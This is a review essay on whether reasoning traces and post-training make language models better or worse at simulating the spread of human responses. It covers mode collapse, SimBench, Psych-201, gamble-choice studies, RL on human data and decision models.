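The first part is the variation that remains in the answer after the model has finished a trace, averaged over all traces. The second part is the variation between traces in how likely a yes is after each one. The table compares three imaginary models with people who split 60/40, which gives a variance of 0.24.

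| Model | Variation after a trace | Variation between traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trace leaves a 60% chance of yes | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Every trace ends firmly, 60% of them in yes | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Every trace ends firmly, 95% of them in yes | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The last model has only a fifth of the human variance because its traces end firmly and nearly all reach the same conclusion. Firm conclusions alone don't reduce the variance this way, since the model in the middle row also ends every trace firmly and still matches people.

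Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which of two gambles a person would choose. When the models reasoned step by step, their answers to a random set of 1,000 problems did not vary at all, even at a temperature of 0.7.

Other studies show that this doesn't always happen. The models that Kamath and colleagues tested usually considered alternative outcomes in their traces but gave similar ratings each time, which fits the last row of the table. But Gemma 4's answers became more varied when it reasoned as a digital twin. Researchers could separate the variation after a single trace from the variation between traces by sampling many answers after each of several traces.

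The formula doesn't apply directly to verbalized distributions, because the model answers with a set of percentages. If every trace ends with "60% yes, 40% no", the model's answers have no variance, but the distribution it states has the human variance of 0.24. Any variation between traces is mostly noise in the estimate, which is why averaging ten stated distributions helped in the study by Ruiz and colleagues. Reasoning can still make the stated percentages too lopsided, as may have happened when DeepSeek-R1 predicted annotators' disagreement.

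### Training that rewards one best answer

A model's answers may already be too narrow before it writes a trace. The usual theoretical argument for this involves Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. If P is the target distribution and Q is the model's, the two versions are

Mass-covering: KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log₂[P(i)/Q(i)]

Mode-seeking: KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ Q(i) log₂[Q(i)/P(i)]

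The mass-covering version weights each option by how common it is in the target, so it heavily penalizes a model for neglecting a common answer. The mode-seeking version weights each option by how often the model chooses it, so it penalizes the model only slightly for neglecting a common answer but heavily for giving a rare one.

For example, suppose 49.5% of people strongly agree with a statement, 1% are neutral and 49.5% strongly disagree. The table compares two models that both match this distribution poorly. Lower numbers are better.

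| Model's answers | Mass-covering | Mode-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Even split (33.3/33.3/33.3) | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Nearly always agrees (98/1/1) | 2.30 | 0.91 |

The model that includes both camps scores better on the mass-covering version, even though it predicts many neutral people who don't exist, while the model that picks one camp scores better on the mode-seeking version.

Base models learn to predict text by minimizing the mass-covering version of KL divergence, which favors spreading probability over everything that appears in the data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on example answers does the same, while reinforcement learning minimizes the mode-seeking version, which favors concentrating probability on a few answers. *SimBench* uses this difference to explain why instruction-tuned models predict too little disagreement among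 people.

#### The reward matters more than the direction

The argument is incomplete because the two versions are minimized by different distributions only when the model can't match its target. If it can, both are zero at Q = P, and neither favors a narrow answer. The more basic problem is that reinforcement learning changes the target.

In the standard method, the model tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting distribution, Q₀. A setting called β controls how much moving away costs. *SimBench*'s argument depends on this method, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives its best possible result:

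Q\*(i) ∝ Q₀(i) exp[r(i)/β]

Here r(i) is the reward for answer i. Suppose a model starts at 60% yes and 40% no. If the reward for yes is β higher than for no, the best result is about 80% yes. If it is 2.5β higher, the best result is about 95% yes. By the same derivation, every answer the model could originally give keeps some probability, so the theory predicts less varied answers, but not identical ones.

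*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts the narrowing. Switching to a mass-covering penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026) proves a limit on how much variety such a penalty preserves when a model learns strategies for solving problems. If the best strategy starts with 60% of the probability and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least 10β, where β is the penalty's weight, the others end up with at most 4% combined.

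#### Help where people agree, harm where they disagree

*SimBench* tested the practical consequence by comparing 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It measured disagreement among people with normalized entropy, where n is the number of options:

H = −Σᵢ P(i) log P(i) / log n

The entropy H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. The team sorted the questions into 25 groups by entropy and calculated how much instruction tuning changed S in each. Tuning raised S by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered S above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76/24 on a yes-or-no question. The correlation between entropy and the change in S was −0.942.

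That correlation is across 25 group averages, and TVD on single questions is far less predictable. In a regression on individual questions, entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in TVD.

Training was also not the only difference in the comparison, because the team read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages. Some of the base models' apparent skill at predicting disagreement may come from always predicting a nearly even split, which would also have worked on the items where annotators disagreed a lot.

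Instruction tuning still raised scores by 4.72 points overall. *SimBench* estimates that narrower predictions lowered scores by 1.74 points, while everything else about the tuned models raised them by 6.46. The team credits the 6.46-point gain to better instruction-following, but that figure also includes any effect of asking for percentages.

#### What later training does to human likeness

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) avoided the change in method by scoring every model the same way. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people judged whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are real words. The researchers fed each transcript to a model and recorded how much probability it assigned to what the person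 did next. A model scores badly if it is confident in a response that the person didn't give.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models predicted people better than their later-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small by the usual convention, under which 0.2 counts as small. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

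Overconfidence can't be the only cause, because after later training, models also picked people's actual responses less often in experiments with a fixed set of choices. Becoming more certain of the same top answers would not have changed how often they did so. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Telling the models a participant's age, education and other details barely changed any of the scores.

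This shows that models trained to reason predict people's responses slightly less well than their base models do, but not that reasoning is the cause. None of the models wrote a reasoning trace during the test, and reasoning models have usually also been trained to follow instructions, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.11 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. That rewards for correct answers caused the drop is an inference from the theory. The OLMo-2 results from Jang and colleagues support it only weakly, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems widened the gap less than either of the earlier training stages did.

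### Calculating what people ought to do

A model can also predict people badly because it expects them to be more rational than they are. This was the main finding of Liu and colleagues, who used 9,831 problems from Choices13k, the collection of gambles that later became part of *SimBench*. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

When GPT-4o predicted people's choices directly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with always taking the option with the higher expected value. With step-by-step prompting, the correlation was 0.94. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.48. Judging by the error figures, GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions favored the option with the lower expected value on only about 3% of the gambles, while the majority of people seem to have chosen it on about 26%.

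The prompt encouraged this by telling the model that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to telling it to compare expected values. GPT-4o could make less rational predictions when asked to. In a side test, the researchers had it predict monkeys' choices, and those predictions were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans were.

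The direct answers weren't a good model of human intuition either. GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers best fit a mixture of weighing the probabilities correctly and ignoring them altogether. Step-by-step prompting raised the correlation with people's real choices for all four models tested with and without it, from 0.48 to 0.61 in GPT-4o's case. The step-by-step answers assumed people were too rational, but they were still better than the direct answers, at least for ranking which gambles people find attractive.

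#### When people follow the norm too

If reasoning moves predictions toward the normative answer, it should bring models closer to people wherever people's answers follow the norm. Liu and colleagues found such a case when they reversed the task. People and models saw that someone had picked one set of candies over others, and judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Earlier research had found that people make these inferences almost as if the other person chose rationally. Step-by-step prompting raised the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices and people's ranking from 0.65 to 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.87.

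A much larger test of training found the same pattern. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with chat versions from the same developers. Each model predicted people's decisions in games, and the researchers counted how often each version's predictions correlated more strongly with what people did.

| Task | Base model better | Chat version better |
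|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In games with several rounds, people retaliate, return favors and build reputations, so their choices depart from simple theory. In one-round games they stay closer to it, and their choices had a correlation of 0.62 with Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The chat versions' predictions were also closer to equilibrium than the base models', with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28 respectively.

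The better model changed even within a single bargaining game. The chat version did better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round, but the base model did better in 82 of 86 from round two onward.

Narrower answers alone would not easily produce this reversal, because a correlation depends mostly on which decisions get higher predictions than others and changes little if a model becomes more confident about every decision. The chat versions seem to have learned to predict different behavior from people. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to training on answers that human raters approve of, but they also note that one-round games are common in textbooks, and the chat versions may be better at recalling the textbook answer.

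As in the Psych-201 study, the models gave token probabilities without writing a reasoning trace, so training alone can pull answers toward the normative ones. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) also suggests this, using questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Step-by-step reasoning helped ChatGPT models avoid the tempting wrong answer, but they solved most of the problems even when told to give only the shortest possible answer, so switching off the trace won't restore human errors that a model no longer makes.

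The pull toward rational answers isn't universal, since the more advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested gave more human-like answers about preferences. It also doesn't easily explain the reversed framing shifts that Kraishan found, because framing would not change a perfectly rational answer.

### Judgements that suffer when put into words

Talking through a judgement can make it worse. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people who described a face were later worse at recognizing it. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, also occurs with some other things that are hard to describe. It did not occur with a spoken statement, which is easy to put into words, and later work did not find it on logical problems.

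Something similar can happen when people learn patterns. After seeing strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, people can often tell which new strings follow them too, without being able to say why. In some experiments, though not all, telling people to look for the rules made them worse at this. When a pattern has exceptions, people who have to explain what they see learn more slowly and make more errors, perhaps because explaining leads them to look for a simple rule.

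In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), who include much of the team behind the gambles paper, used these findings to predict when step-by-step reasoning would harm a model's performance. They expected harm on tasks where deliberation makes people worse, if the reason also applies to models. Language describes faces poorly, for example, whether a person or a model is using it. But people may choose badly after deliberating about many details because they can't remember them all, and that reason doesn't carry over to a model that can reread its prompt.

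For the letter strings, the researchers made 4,400 problems from 100 sets of rules. The model received 15 valid strings and had to classify a new one as valid or invalid, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

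On a smaller set of 440 problems, the reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o got 94.0% answering directly, though these are different models. Step-by-step prompting also made all six vision models worse at matching faces. When models had to learn labels with exceptions, step-by-step prompting increased the number of passes they needed by up to 331%.

In the other three tasks, where the researchers doubted that the human limitation would carry over, the 2024 version of the paper reports no harm from reasoning. The version published in 2025 describes the effects on these tasks as mixed, including some negative ones. The parallel with people is useful for identifying where reasoning may fail, but it doesn't predict this reliably.

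#### Worse answers can be more human

These experiments measured accuracy, and a model can become less accurate while its answers become more like people's. If people got 65% of the letter strings right, for example, reasoning would have brought GPT-4o's accuracy almost exactly to the human level. Finding out whether the model made the same mistakes as people would require comparing individual answers.

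The tasks also differ from most surveys. A question about taxes is already in words, and people can usually give reasons for their answer. *SimBench* cites this research to explain its flat results, but those results don't link the failures to judgements that are hard to describe. The idea seems more relevant to simulating people's taste in music or their first impressions of a face.

Newer studies, some using tasks closer to social prediction, also find that longer reasoning can replace a good first answer with a worse one. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker really meant but sometimes led them to abandon correct first answers about everyday physics and ambiguous wording. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning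 traces were associated with more failures, which could be because hard questions produce both. But limiting the length of the traces reduced the failures, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of them. Both studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' mistakes resembled people's.

### A test that separates the explanations

The most informative questions are those where the popular and normative answers differ. In the earlier example, people choose between a certain $50 and a coin flip for $120. If 70% take the $50, a model that has learned this rate will, without reasoning, choose the $50 in 70% of its sampled answers and state 70% when asked for the percentage. The effect of turning reasoning on should then depend on what causes the harm.

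| If the cause is | Sampled share taking the $50 | Stated share taking the $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that settle on one answer | Rises well above 70% | Stays near 70% |
| Assuming that people follow the norm | Falls well below 70% | Falls well below 70% |
| Judgements that suffer when put into words | Little change, since the gamble is easy to describe | Little change |

If rewarding one best answer causes the shift, the trained model should already be further from 70% than its base model before either writes a trace. Testing this requires both versions of the model, with their predictions measured in the same way.

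The gambles study comes close to the comparison in the table, because Liu and colleagues had models both predict one person's choice at a time and state the share of people who would choose each option. These are GPT-4-Turbo's results:

| Task | Measure | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one person's choice | Correlation with people | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Predict one person's choice | Mean squared error | 0.137 | 0.160 |
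| State the shares | Correlation with people | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| State the shares | Mean squared error | 0.195 | 0.120 |

Reasoning improved the correlation in both tasks, so it helped the model tell which options were more popular. But it increased the error when the model had to pick one answer and reduced it when the model could state percentages. One would expect this if the reasoning trace contains useful information about people and the added error comes from turning that information into a single firm choice.

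This result comes from only one model, however. With Llama 3 70B, reasoning increased the error in both tasks. GPT-4o's results can't settle the matter, because the figures printed for its directly stated shares are identical to Llama 3 70B's step-by-step figures in the other task, which suggests a copying mistake.

The averages also cover all the gambles, and on most of them people prefer the option with the higher expected value. On those gambles, a model makes the same prediction whether it settles on the popular answer or assumes people are rational. The two explanations lead to different predictions on the quarter or so of gambles where most people reject the option with the higher expected value. If the main problem is that reasoning pulls the model toward the rational choice, it should make even the stated percentages less accurate on those gambles.

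## Reasoning trained or guided by human data

Reinforcement learning can reward reasoning traces that lead to accurate predictions of what people do, not just those that solve a problem. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the gambles in Choices13k.

In one problem, people chose between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble is worth $31.70 on average, and about 71% of people took it. The chat model Qwen2.5 7B had to reason step by step and then state what share of people would choose each option. If it predicted a share o for the second option and the real share was p, it earned

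R = 1 − |o − p|

Predicted shares that didn't add up to 100% scored zero, and the model could get a bonus of up to 0.5 for reasoning first and formatting its prediction correctly. The model wrote 12 answers to each problem, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In this problem, predicting 71% receives the full reward of 1, predicting 50% receives 0.79 and predicting 100% receives only 0.71. A model that predicts the right majority but makes it unanimous therefore does worse than one that predicts an even split. Training still favors the answer with the highest reward, but here that answer is the human distribution, so this method avoids the main drawback of rewarding a single correct answer.

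Zhu and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They tested ordinary fine-tuning and a version in which only the human percentages count toward training, borrowed from Centaur, a model discussed below. The table gives the errors on 1,462 problems that they kept out of training.

| Training on human choices | Writes a trace | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
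|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.0694 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.0148 | 12 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 0.0144 | 12 |
| Centaur-style fine-tuning | No | 0.0155 | 12 |

The three trained models did about equally well, with no significant differences between them. Training on human choices greatly improved the predictions, but writing a trace gave no further advantage over answering directly and took far more computation, since the traces were 500 to 650 tokens long. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, did worse with a trace. Its error was 0.0526 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0162 after ordinary fine-tuning, and it failed to calculate and compare expected values in its traces.

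### What the trained traces contain

To find out whether the trained model relied on its traces, Zhu and colleagues swapped traces between the trained and untrained models, after removing the final prediction from each trace. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it used the trained model's traces. The trained model's error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695 after the swap, about the same as the untrained model's original error. Traces from the two fine-tuned models, which had not learned to write traces, did not help the untrained model.

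Most of what the model had learned therefore affected its predictions through the trace. But the traces often included a prediction, so a model given a trace it hadn't written may sometimes have just copied that prediction instead of using the reasoning.

The content of the traces also changed with the training data. For the model trained on human choices, expected value and risk aversion each made up roughly a third of the explanations that GPT-4.1 identified in the traces. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximizer, the traces soon focused on calculating and comparing expected values. They still mentioned risk aversion occasionally, perhaps because the prompt still described the choices as human. When the targets were random percentages, the model learned to predict 50% every time, and its traces turned into nonsense in several languages.

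Another test shows the risk of reading the traces as explanations of human behavior. The researchers invented a population whose choices depended only on each gamble's complexity, meaning its number of possible outcomes, with most people preferring the gamble with fewer. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the explanations in its traces. Some of the explanations ranked above it may have been the same idea under another name, but the traces still included motives that had no influence on the choices. Frequent mentions of risk aversion in the traces are therefore weak evidence that it drives real people's choices.

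### Invented reasons for real shoppers

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested how well models predict what individual Amazon customers will do next. This task is messier than predicting choices between gambles, because gambles are easy to describe in full and thousands of people have already chosen between them. The study used 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 customers who had agreed to share their data. The model received the text and structure of the current page and the customer's earlier actions, and had to predict the next click, search or exit. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, including any search terms.

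The records show what customers did but not why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore wrote a reason for each action after the fact, guided by examples of real customers thinking aloud. If someone filtered for products with at least four stars, the written reason might be that they wanted something comfortable with high ratings. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on the actions alone or on the actions and the invented reasons. The models trained with reasons also wrote a reason before each prediction.

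| Model | Next action, no fine-tuning | Next action, trained on actions | Next action, trained with reasons | Purchase score, actions | Purchase score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.25% | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92 | 33.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.25% | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99 | 30.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.93% | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73 | 33.99 |

The purchase score is an F1 score out of 100. It is high only if the model finds most of the real purchases and rarely predicts one that didn't happen.

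Removing the reasons lowered every score in the table, but the drops varied widely. For Qwen, training on actions raised next-action accuracy by 12.4 points and the reasons added only 0.6. For Llama, the two gains were about equal. The reasons helped more with predicting purchases than next actions. They also raised Qwen's next-action accuracy from 32.0% to 35.1% on a second, smaller shopping dataset.

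It is unclear how much of this came from the models' own reasoning. During testing, only the models trained with reasons received Claude's reasons for the customer's earlier actions. Those reasons may have helped by summarizing what the customer seemed to want.

Without fine-tuning, even large models did worse than the fine-tuned Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted 11.86% of actions and the best Claude model 11.69%, so being a reasoning model made little difference. Both models predicted purchases too often and rarely predicted that a customer would revise a search. One customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned Qwen predicted the correction, while Claude predicted a click on a product.

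### Describing the experiment and guiding the reasoning

Researchers can also use what they know about an experiment to guide the model's reasoning through the prompt. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) divides this guidance into two stages. Context formation describes the experiment, including what differs between its conditions. Context navigation tells the model how to reason about the decision. The baseline prompts, which included neither stage, also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

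In one of their three experiments, people decide whether to queue for a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing, and each period of waiting costs $1. Nobody knows the product's value in one condition, while about half of the buyers know it in the other, so a queue there suggests that the product is good and an empty queue suggests that it isn't. When some buyers were informed, uninformed people bought less often at an empty queue, and longer waits deterred them less.

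With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o did not treat the queue as a signal of quality. It compared the product's average value of $1.75 with the cost of waiting, and bought only when there was no queue. When the prompt described both conditions, GPT-4o bought less often at an empty queue if some buyers were informed, as people did, but it still never joined a queue. It reproduced both human patterns only when the prompt also told it to start with a belief about quality and update that belief based on what the wait suggested.

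The second experiment tested whether people would buy groceries and similar products at various prices. GPT-4o often turned down free products because it treated a price of zero as a mistake. Once the prompt stated that the study varied prices, it bought most often when products were free and less often as the price rose, as people did. In the third experiment, investors had to judge whether offering a refund bonus signaled a good invention.

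The table shows the least guidance each model needed to reproduce the main human findings.

| Experiment | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Description | Description | Description | Description |
| Queue | Both stages | Both stages | Description | Description |
| Crowdfunding | Both stages | Neither | Description | Description |

GPT-5 failed all three experiments with the baseline prompt and passed all three with the description alone. Adding the second stage did not hurt its results but was unnecessary. Kong and colleagues' general conclusion that complex decisions require both stages therefore fits GPT-4o better than GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. A stronger reasoning model may work out a suitable way to reason once the prompt describes the experiment.

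However, passing the queue and crowdfunding experiments required only a statistically significant effect in the right direction, not a similar distribution of choices. GPT-4o's drop in buying at an empty queue was about a third as large as in the original study (a coefficient of −0.42, compared with −1.14), while the change in its response to waiting was almost twice as large (1.60, compared with 0.85).

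The prompts also gave the models information the human participants did not have. The description covered both conditions, and the advice on reasoning came from the original researchers' explanation of their results, which wouldn't exist for a new experiment. Kong and colleagues argue that the baseline failures rule out memorization as the explanation. But the description of the queue experiment included the original paper's condition labels, "Q00" and "Q50", which could have helped a model recall the published result.

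### Reasons from people and reasons from models

A model might predict a person's answer better if it knew that person's reasons. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested this in July 2026 with 94 Indian women. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each of three sunscreen concepts, on a five-point scale, and then explained why. Language models that couldn't see the ratings coded these explanations as reasons for or against buying, such as price, safety or trust in the claims.

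A simple statistical model then predicted the ratings. It was off by 0.863 points on average when it used only the women's background, their sunscreen habits and the product descriptions. Adding the coded reasons reduced the error to 0.625.

Pandey and Jajoo also had a GPT-5-family model infer each woman's reasons from the same background information. They tested these reasons on 30 difficult cases:

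| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Other women's, assigned at random | 1.853 |
| Generated by the language model | 2.276 |

The generated reasons were worse than no reasons. Their main problem was that they repeated the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a language model may list natural ingredients as a reason to buy because the product description does. Reasons extracted from another model's simulated survey answers often increased the error too.

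The women wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so an explanation may partly justify a rating already given. This makes the benefit of using their own reasons less surprising. A researcher who has to ask people for their reasons could also just ask for their ratings. The test shows how much information good reasons would contain, but not that a model can produce them.

Another test suggests that the difficulty is partly in choosing among plausible reactions. For each woman and product, a model wrote answers as a skeptic, a balanced respondent and an enthusiast. Picking the best of the three using the woman's real answer was much more accurate than averaging them, but a selector that couldn't see her real answer did little better than the average. Ruiz and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to choose among ten reasoning traces.

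### Predicting people without a written trace

Centaur, the best-known model trained on human behavior, predicts each participant's next response directly, without written reasoning. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, *Centaur*) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama model and existing psychological models did. This included some tasks that were not in its training data, so what it learned from human responses carried over to new tasks without written reasoning.

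Decision models, which spread in the fall of 2026, also produce no reasoning trace. They take a description of a situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in a single step. Their developers trained them for practical uses such as sorting customer requests, not for imitating people. In November 2026, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared 10 decision models with 8 language models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

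The four decision models that lead on general benchmarks (Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity's model) came closer to the human distribution than the language models did in all three settings:

- In a survey about how households would respond to a 10% rise or fall in income, they had a lower KL divergence in all 36 comparisons.
- In five classic economic games, they had a lower Wasserstein distance in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the remaining one was a tie.
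- When job applicants chose between a standard job and a more flexible one, the share of people choosing the flexible job changed gradually with the pay gap. The decision models reproduced this gradual change, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

The other decision models were generally worse, and some did little better than a uniform guess.

Decision models were worse than language models at giving typical answers in the economic games. Saxena and colleagues measured this with what they call a Turing test, the probability that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random person's answer. Every language model beat all four leading decision models. But this measure favors models that give a narrow range of answers. If people split 60/30/10, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 40%, while people compared with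 one another score 27%.

The decision models' lead in the games can also be explained by people's answers, which were sometimes so close to evenly spread that a uniform guess did well. The guess was closer to people than Jev was, and the best decision model was closer than the guess by only 2.4% of the answer range. All the language models were further from people than the guess.

The comparison also gave the two kinds of model different tasks. The decision models stated probabilities, while the language models had to pick a single answer each time, which usually makes their answers vary too little. A fairer test would have asked the language models for probabilities too. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which appears in both groups, suggest that the difference in task matters. As a decision model returning probabilities, it matched the leading decision models on the household survey, but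 as a language model picking single answers, it was further from people's answers than a guess that gives every option equal probability.

The study also includes a small test of reasoning. In the games, turning on thinking moved Qwen3.5 4B closer to the human distribution by about 9% of the answer range and made its answers more typical. The temperature was also higher with thinking on (1.0 instead of 0.7), which may explain part of the change. Even with thinking on, Qwen was further from people than a uniform guess, by about 8% of the range. Gemini 3.8 Flash was closer to people in the games at its default reasoning level than at the low level, by about 2% of the range, but the level made almost no difference in the other two settings.

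### Does simulating a society require simulating thought?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* that a useful simulation needs more than accurate answers. It also has to show how people form their beliefs and what would change them. A model might match current support for surveillance cameras without representing what that support depends on. We would then have little reason to trust its prediction of how people would react if the police became more open about how they use the footage.

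Li and colleagues propose interviewing people about their reasons and turning the answers into a map of causes and effects. In an example based on an interview, transparency reduces a person's worries about privacy, which reduces their opposition to cameras. High transparency lowers the calculated probability of opposition from 0.7 to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and Li and colleagues don't test whether the method predicts real changes of mind.

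One objection is that a coherent simulation could be less realistic, because people contradict themselves and often invent reasons after making a decision. Li and colleagues reply that they are not asking for perfect consistency. They argue that people's contradictions still come from their memories, values and beliefs about causes, and that a simulation should reproduce how people arrive at those contradictions.

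A stronger objection is that a model can predict people accurately without reasoning like them. Lu and colleagues argue this for predicting a shopper's next action, where a reasoning trace only has to improve the prediction. They accept that simulated interviews, or research into why people act as they do, would need reasoning that resembles human thought, and suggest training on recordings of people thinking aloud. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes a compatible position, questioning whether a model that predicts behavior well must share some of the mechanisms of human thought.

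Models with and without reasoning traces predicted people's choices on gambles equally well, which favors the view that prediction doesn't require simulated thought. But the test problems were the same kind of gamble as the training problems. Li and colleagues are more concerned with changed conditions, and they would expect errors like GPT-4o's in the queue experiment, where it ignored the arrival of informed buyers. Guiding its reasoning helped, but in the crowdfunding experiment the guidance that worked was to calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule and compare expected values, which is probably not how most of the human investors decided.

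Predicting behavior in new situations may depend more on a good theory than on imitating thought. Manning and Horton (2025) combine theories of behavior with human data from related experiments to predict what people will do in new strategic games. Researchers could test the disagreement directly by training two copies of a model on the same human choices, one with reasoning traces and one without, and comparing their predictions under conditions absent from the training data.
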